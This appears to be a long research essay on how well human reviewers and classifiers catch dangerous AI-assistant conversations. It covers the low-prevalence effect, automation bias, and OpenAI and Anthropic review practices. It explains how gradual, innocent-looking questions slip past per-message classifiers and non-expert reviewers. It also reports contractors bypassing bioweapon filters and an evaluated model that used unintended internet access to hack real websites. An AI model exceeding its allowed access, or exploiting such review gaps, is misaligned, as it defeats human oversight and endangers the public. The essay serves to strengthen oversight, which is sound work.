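In the example, the non-expert's hit rate stayed at 60% however rare the concerning cases were. In real searches, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for a tool in pictures cluttered with other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, most earlier experiments on visual search had put a target in half or all of the pictures, although radiologists had already worried that rarity might matter.

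Later experiments have repeatedly found the effect, sometimes in a stronger form. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites three papers in which untrained people missed 40% or more of targets that appeared in 10% of pictures or fewer. Training does not remove the effect, since researchers have also found it in radiologists and airport screeners. Drivers are also more likely to miss road hazards when hazards are rare.

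Targets in medicine are about as rare as those in the invented queue. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America are likely to have it. Radiologists have missed as many as 30% of targets, and baggage screeners as many as 95%. The baggage figure comes from undercover tests in which people deliberately hid forbidden items, so rarity can't be the whole explanation.

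Researchers have proposed several causes. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* describes two: people raise their threshold, demanding more evidence before they call something a target, and they stop looking too soon when they haven't found one. If weeks of harmless flags raise the non-expert's threshold for escalating until their false alarm rate falls from 5% to 1%, their hit rate falls from 60% to about 33%, with no change in sensitivity. They would then catch 30 of the 90 concerning conversations instead of 54.

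It is partly sensible for reviewers to require more evidence when concerning cases are rarer, because the best threshold for flagging is also higher then. It is a mistake if they consider how rare the cases are but not how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

Attention may matter more than the threshold. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and examined how often their minds wandered. They attribute most misses of rare targets to these lapses. If a reviewer's mind wandered during a fifth of cases and they cleared all of those, they would catch about 43 of the 90. A stricter threshold would not reduce these misses, because the reviewer wasn't really reading those conversations.

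### What helps, and what doesn't

Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways of reducing the effect, including having two people search together, making people respond more slowly, giving them several kinds of target to find, and mixing in common targets in the hope that they would then notice the rare ones. According to *Individual differences*, only one method helped people find more rare targets. It interrupted long stretches of rare targets without feedback with short bursts of common targets with feedback. The bursts also raised false alarms, as one would expect if they mainly lowered the threshold.

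In these experiments, having people search in pairs did not solve the problem of missed cases, so double review may not solve it for a company either. Giving searchers more time didn't solve it, though reviewers still need enough time to read a long transcript. A queue full of easily recognised violations, such as crude threats, may do little to prepare reviewers for a rare series of ordinary-looking questions.

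Reward has worked better in at least one study. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people looked for several targets at once, some common and some rare, and reward reduced the effect of rarity. A company could give reviewers more credit for a correct escalation than it takes away for a wrong one. Researchers have also tried planting known targets among the real material, a method companies can use to test reviewers as well.

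People do even worse with rare targets when they know only the general kind of thing to look for. *How did I miss that?* is about abnormalities that radiologists overlook while looking for something else. In one of its experiments, people searched for specific objects and, at the same time, for anything in certain broad categories. When the two kinds of target were equally common, people missed 9% of the specific targets and 23% of the broad ones. When specific targets were four times as common, people missed 5% of them and 37.5% of the broad ones. The gap disappeared only when broad targets were four times as common.

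A reviewer is in a similar position. A threat naming a school is fairly specific, while "questions that together amount to something dangerous" is a very broad category, and reviewers presumably see examples of it much less often.

Rarity sometimes makes people less strict about what counts as a target. In 2018, David Levari and colleagues showed people a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue. As the blue dots became rare, people started to call purple dots blue. In similar experiments, people found neutral faces threatening when threatening ones became rare, and objected to innocuous research proposals when unethical ones did. A reviewer who hasn't seen a real case in months might therefore start to see a chemistry student's homework as dangerous.

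Feedback seems to influence whether people become more or less willing to call something a target when targets are rare. Levari's participants weren't told whether they were right, while people in the search experiments often are. In a 2021 experiment that combined the two lines of research, people who received feedback became less willing, and people without it became more willing. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines the results of many experiments to study how feedback moves the threshold.

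Reviewers at AI companies probably get lopsided feedback, because appeals reveal some false alarms but few misses are discovered. If they learn mainly from appeals, they will learn to escalate less. No experiment has tested this with reviewers of AI conversations.

The size of the low-prevalence effect in such reviewers is also unknown. Wolfe's participants looked for tools in pictures, which takes seconds, while these reviewers may have to connect things said on different days. The classifier should help by making concerning cases much less rare, from one in 100,000 to about one in 112 in the example. But Wolfe's participants missed 30% of tools at roughly that rarity, even though they all knew what a tool looks like.

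### Long shifts and upsetting material

People also get worse the longer they watch. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines late in a watch. He had people watch a clock face for two hours while a pointer moved round it in regular steps. They had to press a key whenever the pointer jumped a double step, which it did occasionally. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Performance held up when people alternated half-hours of watching and rest, or when Mackworth told them how they were doing.

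*Use-inspired basic research* distinguishes classic studies of attention, where a signal such as Mackworth's double step disappears in a moment, from medical screening, where an X-ray stays in view until the reader moves on. A transcript also stays in view, so reviewers whose attention drifts can reread it if they notice the lapse and have time before the next item in the queue. Mackworth's numbers therefore don't apply directly to reviewers, but shorter reading sessions are an easy precaution.

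Social media companies have employed moderators for much longer than AI companies have, and those moderators work quickly. In 2020, Paul Barrett of New York University reported that about 15,000 people moderated Facebook and had around three million items a day to review. Even if all of them had worked every day, each would have had 200 items a day and less than two and a half minutes for each one. Barrett also noted that Mark Zuckerberg had acknowledged that reviewers made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. Most of those items were single posts, and a long conversation with a chatbot would take much longer to review.

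The material can harm the people who read it. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators over psychological harm from the work. When Ruth Spence and colleagues surveyed content moderators, more than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress, and those who saw distressing material more often were worse off. Supportive colleagues and feedback about the importance of the work seemed to help.

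These studies measured distress, not accuracy, so they don't show that strained moderators miss more, though exhaustion very likely has some effect. A gradual series of technical questions is seldom upsetting, but a reviewer may open it right after reading a suicide note and could easily be relieved to find something that looks like coursework.

### The small team at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* states that when the company detects users who are planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to "a small team trained on our usage policies", which can ban accounts. The post doesn't give the team's size.

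*Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, a story from the journalism non-profit Pulitzer Center, describes "a tiny group tasked with trawling through millions of ChatGPT messages" that cannot keep up with the disturbing content. A former team member, called Sarah in the story, used to feel as if she read people's diaries for a living.

Suicidal conversations give some idea of how much work human review could involve. OpenAI's data show that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) calculates that this would be over 1.35 million people out of 900 million. If reviewers spent five minutes on each person, they would need 112,500 hours a week, or about 2,800 full-time staff. OpenAI doesn't claim to have people read all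 these conversations. Its post describes human review for threats to others and a model that directs suicidal users to crisis lines and professional help.

When a team can't read every flag, its size can matter more than its skill. If the hypothetical 10,090 flags from earlier arrived every day, a team of 20 people who each read 96 cases in an eight-hour shift would read 1,920 of them, or 19%. If they picked flags at random, 20 non-experts would catch about 10 of the day's 100 concerning conversations, and 20 specialists would catch about 15. Reading every flag would take 105 non-experts, who would catch 54.

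A sensible team reads the most alarming conversations first, which is right when someone is threatening to attack a school tomorrow. But this puts a series of mild questions at the back of a queue that grows by 8,000 cases a day. Reviewers may never reach it, or may reach it only after the assistant has given the answers. A ban would then prevent further questions, but the user would keep what they had learned.

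A small team also has to decide what to look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that when some users' conversations with ChatGPT were becoming delusional or suicidal, OpenAI did not see how widespread the problem was. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

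### Eleven months without filters at Anthropic

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026) that a very large number of conversations at the company had skipped both the classifier and the reviewers. The details here come from The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and judge their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the models without these classifiers, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic found that many vendors' checks were too weak to keep out someone seeking a biological weapon.

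The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to a reviewer. These conversations could not be flagged, so the skill of Anthropic's reviewers made no difference.

Reading 133 million exchanges at a minute each would take a person more than a thousand working years. Anthropic instead had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people sent in the period for harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of these on the same systems. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get a model to misbehave so that the company can fix it.

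Staff then read the 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. None clearly showed concerning misuse, although a handful were potentially dual-use. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The search shows how much software can reduce reviewers' workload. At five minutes each, 92 transcripts take less than one working day to review. But staff could find only what the model had flagged, and Anthropic had instructed it to flag harmful content. If the model assessed messages one at a time, it could have missed a gradual series of messages that each looked harmless. The conversations were short, which is somewhat reassuring, although a contractor could have spread the series across many of them.

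The review was weaker for the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic writes in a footnote that somebody with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and a red-teaming role would have been enough cover for real misuse. Knowing that a transcript came from red-teaming therefore explains why it looks dangerous but doesn't show that it was harmless. If the 30 transcripts staff read came from the 378 that the model had flagged, they left 348 unread. If ten of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time.

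Anthropic did not consider the human feedback platforms as a source of risk in its first report of this kind, in February 2026. It has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed at that time from very low to low. It also says the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks this is the right concern, and is troubled by how long such mistakes last and how widely they spread before anyone notices.

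After an outsider's tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed another problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The flaw remained open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

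Rarity can't explain every failure to notice. thezvi points to an Anthropic evaluation in which a model had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and, in three incidents, hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to go back and look.

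## Can automated summaries and classifiers make up for missing expertise?

Anthropic could search its 133 million unfiltered exchanges only because a model did most of the reading. A model may also be better at virology than the people who review its conversations. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. So a company could try using software to supply the knowledge its reviewers lack.

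Software could judge a whole conversation instead of one message, carry facts that matter for safety from one conversation to the next, or explain to the reviewer, as a specialist would, why a flagged case is worrying. Companies have said more about the first two, but only the third directly gives the reviewer knowledge they lack.

### Judging the whole conversation

Suppose a classifier flags anything at least 50 times as likely to come from a croissant-maker as from another home baker. The questions about butter, folding and chilling had ratios of 3, 10 and 4. A classifier that scores each message separately flags none of them. One that scores the whole conversation multiplies the ratios, gets 120 and flags the user. Scoring the whole conversation can also clear someone, such as a user who mentioned at the start that they were making a pie.

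Software can also check all 34,220 sets of three messages that the woman in the birthday example would have had to consider, but checking more sets turns up more coincidences. If one harmless set in 100,000 looked like a plan by chance, and the sets were independent, about 29% of harmless conversations of that length would contain at least one such set. The software therefore has to distinguish meaningful combinations from coincidences, just as a human reader does.

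OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated systems that search across conversations for dangerous patterns that nobody could recognise from a single point. This closely matches gradual information-gathering. The card covers three models that OpenAI treats as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. In September, OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra also reported safer replies in severe cases where the danger emerges from the broader context and the user never asks for anything explicitly harmful.

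### Notes carried between conversations

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", short, factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI keeps them "only for a limited time", without saying how long, and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They are not meant to personalise ChatGPT or serve as its general memory.

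The notes inform ChatGPT's own replies. If an earlier conversation suggested that a user might hurt somebody, ChatGPT can answer a later, ordinary-looking request more cautiously, withholding details, calming the situation or suggesting something safer. OpenAI doesn't describe showing the notes to human reviewers, so they are evidence of what software can retain, but not of how a reviewer would use it.

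OpenAI tested the May updates on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations, and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response.

| Improvement in safe responses | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

The updates also included new training and revised policies. These presumably produced most of the gains within a single conversation, since the notes concern earlier conversations.

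These percentages are hard to interpret because OpenAI gives no starting point. If they are relative, an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 60% of tests to 90%, or from 10% to 15%. The tests were also deliberately difficult, so the results don't measure how often ChatGPT responds safely to real users.

Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is a little worrying. It could mean that two-thirds of the notes lost one point, or that about one in six got the lowest possible score and the rest were perfect. A mistake in a note matters more than a mistake in one reply, because the model may use the note again in later conversations.

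Neither score covers notes that the model should have written but didn't. Such omissions are probably the more serious weakness for gradual information-gathering. A short summary leaves out most of a conversation, so choosing what to include requires knowing what will matter later. A model summarising the woman's lunch with her friend would have had to record the lemon cake before anybody suspected a party. Signs of despair or anger are easier to notice. In OpenAI's example, the first conversation contains subtle signs of harmful intent, which give the model a reason to write a note. A series of technical questions may never contain such signs.

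Psychiatrists and psychologists, including specialists in suicide prevention and forensic psychology, advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to consider and for how long. A version for biology would need similar advice from other specialists, who would have to identify the combinations of ordinary facts worth keeping. It would also have to record what many harmless students ask, so keeping summaries for only a limited time would matter more for privacy. But the software could then not connect questions asked far apart.

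In May, the work covered only self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI wrote that it "may explore" similar methods for biology or cyber safety. A brief search found no later announcement that it had done so.

In a related step, OpenAI said in a post of 30 October that ChatGPT would be more conservative about sharing information that could be misused when a user's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The rollout was due to begin within weeks. This is a sensible use of context, and it affects factual questions as well as emotional ones, but it still depends on the user having shown a warning sign. According to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026), OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which could include the missing figures.

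### Rules that experts help to write

Anthropic took a different approach with Fable 5, which it launched with almost all biology questions blocked. The company expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but it thought misuse could be catastrophic and didn't want to delay the model for everyone else while it refined the classifier. When the classifier flags a request, the system sends it to a fallback model, Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

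On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a classifier update that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The classifier's revised rules, which Anthropic calls its "constitution", describe harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the rules. Anthropic checked that the retrained classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research.

People asking about symptoms, lab results or coursework should therefore see far fewer fallbacks, and Fable 5 can help doctors and nurses with more of their work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

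Anthropic attributes the improvement both to moving the boundary between allowed and blocked content and to a classifier that better distinguishes harmless from dual-use questions. In signal detection terms, the first changes the threshold and the second raises sensitivity. We can't tell how much each contributed from the 85% drop in biology requests sent to Opus 5 alone. If the classifier had sent 1,000 such requests before the update, it would now send about 150, but to separate the two effects we would also need to know how many harmful requests it caught before and after. Anthropic says only that it "generally" still catches them.

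This method makes good use of scarce expertise. A few specialists can improve the written rules once, and the classifier then applies them to every conversation, including those no reviewer would have opened. It also reduces the need to connect questions, because if every virology request goes to a weaker model, nobody has to work out that the fifth one is dangerous in combination with the earlier four.

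But that simplicity is a problem for scientists, because the classifier treats a vaccine researcher's request much like a would-be attacker's. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure medicine whose developers isolated toxic components of snake venom. Neither a classifier nor a human reviewer can distinguish that project from a harmful one using only a rule about the subject of a request.

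### Whether two judges are better than one

Automated systems can also write explanations for the reviewer. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes systems in which a language model handles easy moderation cases itself. For hard cases, such as those with ambiguous intent, it gives a human reviewer its reasons and points to the relevant part of the policy. This is meant to help the reviewer decide faster, more accurately and more consistently.

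A reviewer can't learn from a policy clause on weapons that two laboratory techniques are related, so for technical subjects the model would have to explain the science too. Whether the explanation improves the final decision depends on how well people work with software that draws on more knowledge than they have.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly

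g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores,

with a small correction for small samples. Compared with people alone, the combinations did better, with a g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average combination ahead of about 74% of people working alone. But compared with whichever of the two was better on its own, the combinations did worse, with a g of −0.23.

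When people were better than the AI to begin with, combining the two gave better results than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54).

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little idea when the AI was mistaken, so they sometimes overruled it when it was right.

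A non-expert moderator reading about toxicology is probably in a similar position to the people judging hotel reviews. The same moderator may be better than the software at noticing that a user's story about their job doesn't make sense, and for that task the bird experiment is the better comparison. None of the experiments tested tasks quite like these. In over 95% of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, so they provide little evidence about other arrangements.

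Most of those experiments used older AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using an automated process to find and analyse new studies. They found the same pattern in 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments measured the AI by itself. AI agents did the screening and extraction, and the human checks on their work were small, but the results agree with those from the earlier, almost entirely separate set of studies, which makes a serious error less likely.

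The comparison with people alone has some relevance. For legal or ethical reasons, a company may want a person to make the final decision about a ban or a call to the police, even if software would be more accurate. Help that improves that person's decisions is then worth having. But if the company cares only about catching more dangerous conversations, it should also check whether the software would catch more without the person.

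People and AI systems can be more accurate together than either is alone if they make different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 realistic cases. Groups that combined diagnoses from people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because their errors tended to cancel out. However, the people in the study were medical professionals, who had the expertise to make their own diagnoses.

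### How Google DeepMind divided the work

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found a way to combine non-experts' judgments with an AI system's that was more accurate than either alone. The people and the AI checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini for factual accuracy. The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among them.

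The system estimated its confidence by answering each question 50 times and measuring how often it reached the same verdict. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore used the people's answers for these 280 sentences and the AI's for the other 1,638. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a net gain of about 30 correct verdicts.

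The study then tested nine ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences. Showing the AI's verdict with its reasoning and evidence helped most when the AI was right, but it made people significantly worse when the AI was wrong, so their average barely changed. Only one version helped when the AI was right without hurting when it was wrong. It showed search results and short quotations from web pages, but not the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence. With this help, people's votes raised the accuracy of the whole system to 91.3%.

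The benefit had disappeared when the researchers returned to the same pool of people, who by then had more practice. Individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A company that tests an assistant on new reviewers could therefore be wrong about its effect a few months later.

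Reviewers at AI companies can't fully copy this arrangement. Jain and colleagues' system sent people the sentences it had classified with low confidence. A classifier may wrongly rate a gradual series as harmless with high confidence, and then no one would review it. The people in the experiment could also look up a claim online and understand what they found, which is harder with a claim about protein chemistry.

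A larger study on safety tasks was less encouraging. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The tasks included recognising deceptive AI behaviour and unsafe plans. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%, but they were often right on different items. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time.

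The researchers found no reliable way to tell when to use the human's answer and when to use the AI's. They tested 260 set-ups for choosing between the two, and even with the best rule for each set-up, the results were on average 0.3 percentage points worse than always using the better source. Confidence was a poor guide, because both people and models often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

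### Following the machine into its mistakes

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) defines automation bias as people's tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations. This bias can reduce overall accuracy, but the bigger problem is that it undermines the purpose of having a second judge, since a reviewer who repeats the software's mistakes can't correct them.

Shi and colleagues found that, without help, the groups were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. That fell to 20.6% when they saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. When Gemini instead split the task into smaller questions and answered most of them in advance, accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. With help, people did better on the items the models got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed and did not reveal the problem.

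People recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help, but only 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's. The suggestions did make them better at recognising safe plans, so a company counting wrongful bans could easily mistake the effect for an improvement.

Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons don't prove that the help caused the changes. The following example assumes that it did, and that a reviewer would be affected in the same proportion. Software misses 30 of 100 concerning conversations, and a reviewer who reads all 100 recognises 60% of them unaided. If their mistakes are unrelated and either can escalate a case, they both miss 12 conversations. If the reviewer sees the software's assessment first and becomes 44% less likely to correct it, they both miss about 20.

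Showing several answers instead of one doesn't necessarily prevent this. When Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on a test of AI lies and 16% on a test of alignment and values. They didn't know which answer Sonnet had ranked first, so they can't have been deferring to its ranking. The wrong answer may have come with a more convincing rationale.

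Showing people arguments on both sides has worked better than giving them a single recommendation. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, had 450 members of the public report illegal social media posts and choose the German law that each one broke. A third worked alone, a third saw one recommended law with a short justification, and the rest saw arguments for and against several laws. When the AI favoured the wrong law, 46% of people with a single recommendation still chose correctly, compared with 74% of those who saw both sides. When the AI was right, the two groups did about equally well (87% and 82%), though people who saw both sides took about 16% longer.

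The most damaging errors were near misses, where the AI suggested a law close to the right one. People noticed irrelevant suggestions more easily. A mistaken summary of a gradual series of questions would probably be a near miss too, since "a student revising for an exam" plausibly describes almost any set of chemistry questions.

The participants in this experiment had to sort posts they had already decided to report, whereas a reviewer must decide whether there is anything to report. Sekwenz and colleagues also excluded some people for reporting harmless posts, so the results provide little evidence about false alarms.

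### Explanations that the reader can't check

Suppose software flags the questions about butter, folding and chilling, and offers one of two explanations. The first is that the user is making croissants, because folding cold butter into dough creates layers. The second is that the user is making brioche, because cold butter makes brioche rise. Both would sound plausible to a non-baker, but a baker would reject the second at once, because yeast makes brioche rise and bakers usually knead soft butter into the dough.

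The non-baker can check that the user asked about butter, but not the reasoning that follows "because", since that takes expertise in baking. Similarly, a non-expert reviewer reading an explanation of a toxicology case could verify the quotations but would have to take the science on trust.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, reproduced this situation with school leavers and difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, as correct or incorrect. The rates below follow from the published figures. As before, d′ measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

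| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 0.2 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 0.3 |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% | 0.5 |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 0.6 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.5 |

One-sided arguments made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. The model's full reasoning did as well as the two-sided version on d′ and overall accuracy, so the results don't quite support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the two-sided version improved people's ability to tell right from wrong. People accepted the fewest wrong answers with the two-sided version, which matters most if a wrong answer is dangerous. But with only 25 people in each group, even the gap in accuracy between the best versions and no explanation (60.4%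 against 53.8%) could be due to chance.

Another experiment found a much larger benefit. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. They were right 48.5% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer and 72.5% when they also saw its explanation. With the explanation, they even corrected more of the AI's mistakes (47.5%, compared with 27.5% without it). Explanations written by human experts raised overall accuracy only to 55.5%.

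The difference may come from what the reader can verify. LSAT questions mostly test reasoning about a passage in front of the reader, so a careful person can find a flaw in the explanation by comparing it with the text. Much of the knowledge needed to check an explanation of a chemistry problem is not in the problem itself, and a non-expert hasn't learned it. This is only one possible reason, as the two experiments differed in many ways. Even with the LSAT, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

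More persuasive explanations are unlikely to help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more without making them more accurate on average, and fewer of those who saw persuasive explanations exceeded the AI's accuracy. *From Plausible to Actionable* also points out that the factors that influenced a model's output can differ from those in its explanation, so a reviewer might carefully assess a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the flag.

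Novices tend to be bad at making up for missing expertise by asking the software more questions. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a paper on beginners in machine learning, cites research showing that they have trouble asking good questions, picking out the relevant parts of the answers and verifying them.

A non-expert might therefore be better served by an explanation that requires less trust. Software could give a reviewer a checklist like the one coders had in the interview experiments, showing what making a croissant requires and which of the user's messages concern each item. The reviewer could check every match. They would still have to trust the list, but a specialist could check it once, in advance, instead of checking a new explanation for every case.

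That would also divide the work, with software and specialists handling the technical links while the reviewer focuses on the user's own words. In the 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the evidence is still limited. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain over the better of people or AI alone (g = 0.22) could have been due to chance. None of the three involved conversations with an AI assistant.

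## What should human review be relied on to do?

A company can rely on a non-expert reviewer to recognise an open threat, or to see that a classifier has mistaken a crime novel for a plan, but not to notice that five questions about laboratory technique are part of a gradual attempt to gather information. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious mostly makes them escalate more conversations of all kinds, so a company that wants to catch these attempts has to change what it asks reviewers to decide.

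### Escalating what the reviewer doesn't understand

Under the usual rule, reviewers escalate cases that seem worrying. This fails for gradual information-gathering, because a reviewer without the relevant knowledge sees nothing to worry about. The company could instead have reviewers escalate by subject. A non-baker who doesn't realise that a conversation is about croissants can still tell that it's about baking and pass it to a baker.

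The drawback is the specialist time this takes. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,090 flagged conversations in the earlier invented example are about dual-use science, and that 30 of those are concerning. Assume also that non-experts still have a hit rate of 60%, that specialists have a hit rate of 85%, and that each case takes five minutes to review.

| Which technical cases go to a specialist | Concerning cases the specialist sees | Concerning cases caught | Specialist hours |
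|---|---|---|---|
| Those that worry a non-expert | 18 | 15 | 6 |
| Those that worry a non-expert, and half of the rest | 24 | 20 | 44 |
| All of them | 30 | 26 | 83 |

The middle row is for a company that can't afford the approach in the last row. Its non-experts also escalate a conversation when they can't explain what the answers, taken together, would let somebody do. The table is based on the assumption that they do this in half of the cases they would otherwise clear. That may be optimistic, since the novices who sorted physics problems by their surface features had no sense that they were missing anything.

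Having reviewers explain in writing what a conversation would enable the user to do might help them notice what they don't understand. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to explain in writing how the devices worked. People rated their understanding lower afterwards. Similarly, a reviewer who has to finish the sentence "with these answers, the user could now..." may discover that they can't. But the reviewer will have just read the assistant's clear explanations, which may make them feel that they understand more than they do. Nobody appears to have tested the idea on reviewers.

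Specialists would still need a common threshold from the company, since experts can disagree widely about how much risk to tolerate.

### How DNA companies handle a suspicious order

Companies that make DNA to order have used specialist follow-up for well over a decade. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, use software to compare each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. Someone with training in bioinformatics then examines the matches. Many are harmless, because dangerous microbes share a lot of genes with harmless relatives. If a match still looks concerning, staff ask the customer where they work and what the DNA is for, and can refuse the order or contact the authorities.

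Two features of this arrangement would suit AI companies. The first person to look at a match already knows the subject, so the process doesn't rely on a lay reader becoming suspicious. The customer can also explain before the company decides. A biologist whose conversation worries a reviewer could answer the same questions by email, and many would probably prefer that to a ban followed by an appeal.

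Specialist follow-up is expensive, though. Diane DiEuliis, Sarah Carter and Gigi Kwik Gronvall warned in 2017 that screening could be expensive for DNA companies, while competitors that didn't screen avoided the expense. A specialist who earns $100 an hour and spends half an hour on a match costs the company $50, whether the DNA sells for $40 or $4,000. At that rate, half an hour spent reviewing a conversation would cost more than two months of a $20-a-month chatbot subscription.

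Reviewing conversations differs from screening DNA orders in two ways. DNA takes days to make, so a company can ask questions before shipping it. An assistant answers in seconds, so the specialist reads the answer after the user has, unless software holds it back. A DNA order is also a single object that software can compare with a list, which it cannot do with a series of questions.

A two-stage process doesn't guarantee good results either. In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran with the FBI's approval and reported in 2024, 36 of 38 DNA providers shipped material that they should have questioned. That count doesn't separate software failures from human ones, but it is a reason not to assume that a procedure works just because a company has one.

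### Reading the rest of the conversation

A specialist needs to see the questions to connect them, as the Moscow procurement case showed. A company could limit the intrusion on users' privacy by showing the flagged exchange first and opening more of the history when the reviewer gives a reason. That works for threats, because the flagged message usually provides a reason. But a reviewer who sees nothing wrong with one exchange in a series of technical questions has no reason to ask for more, so the relevant history should come with the case.

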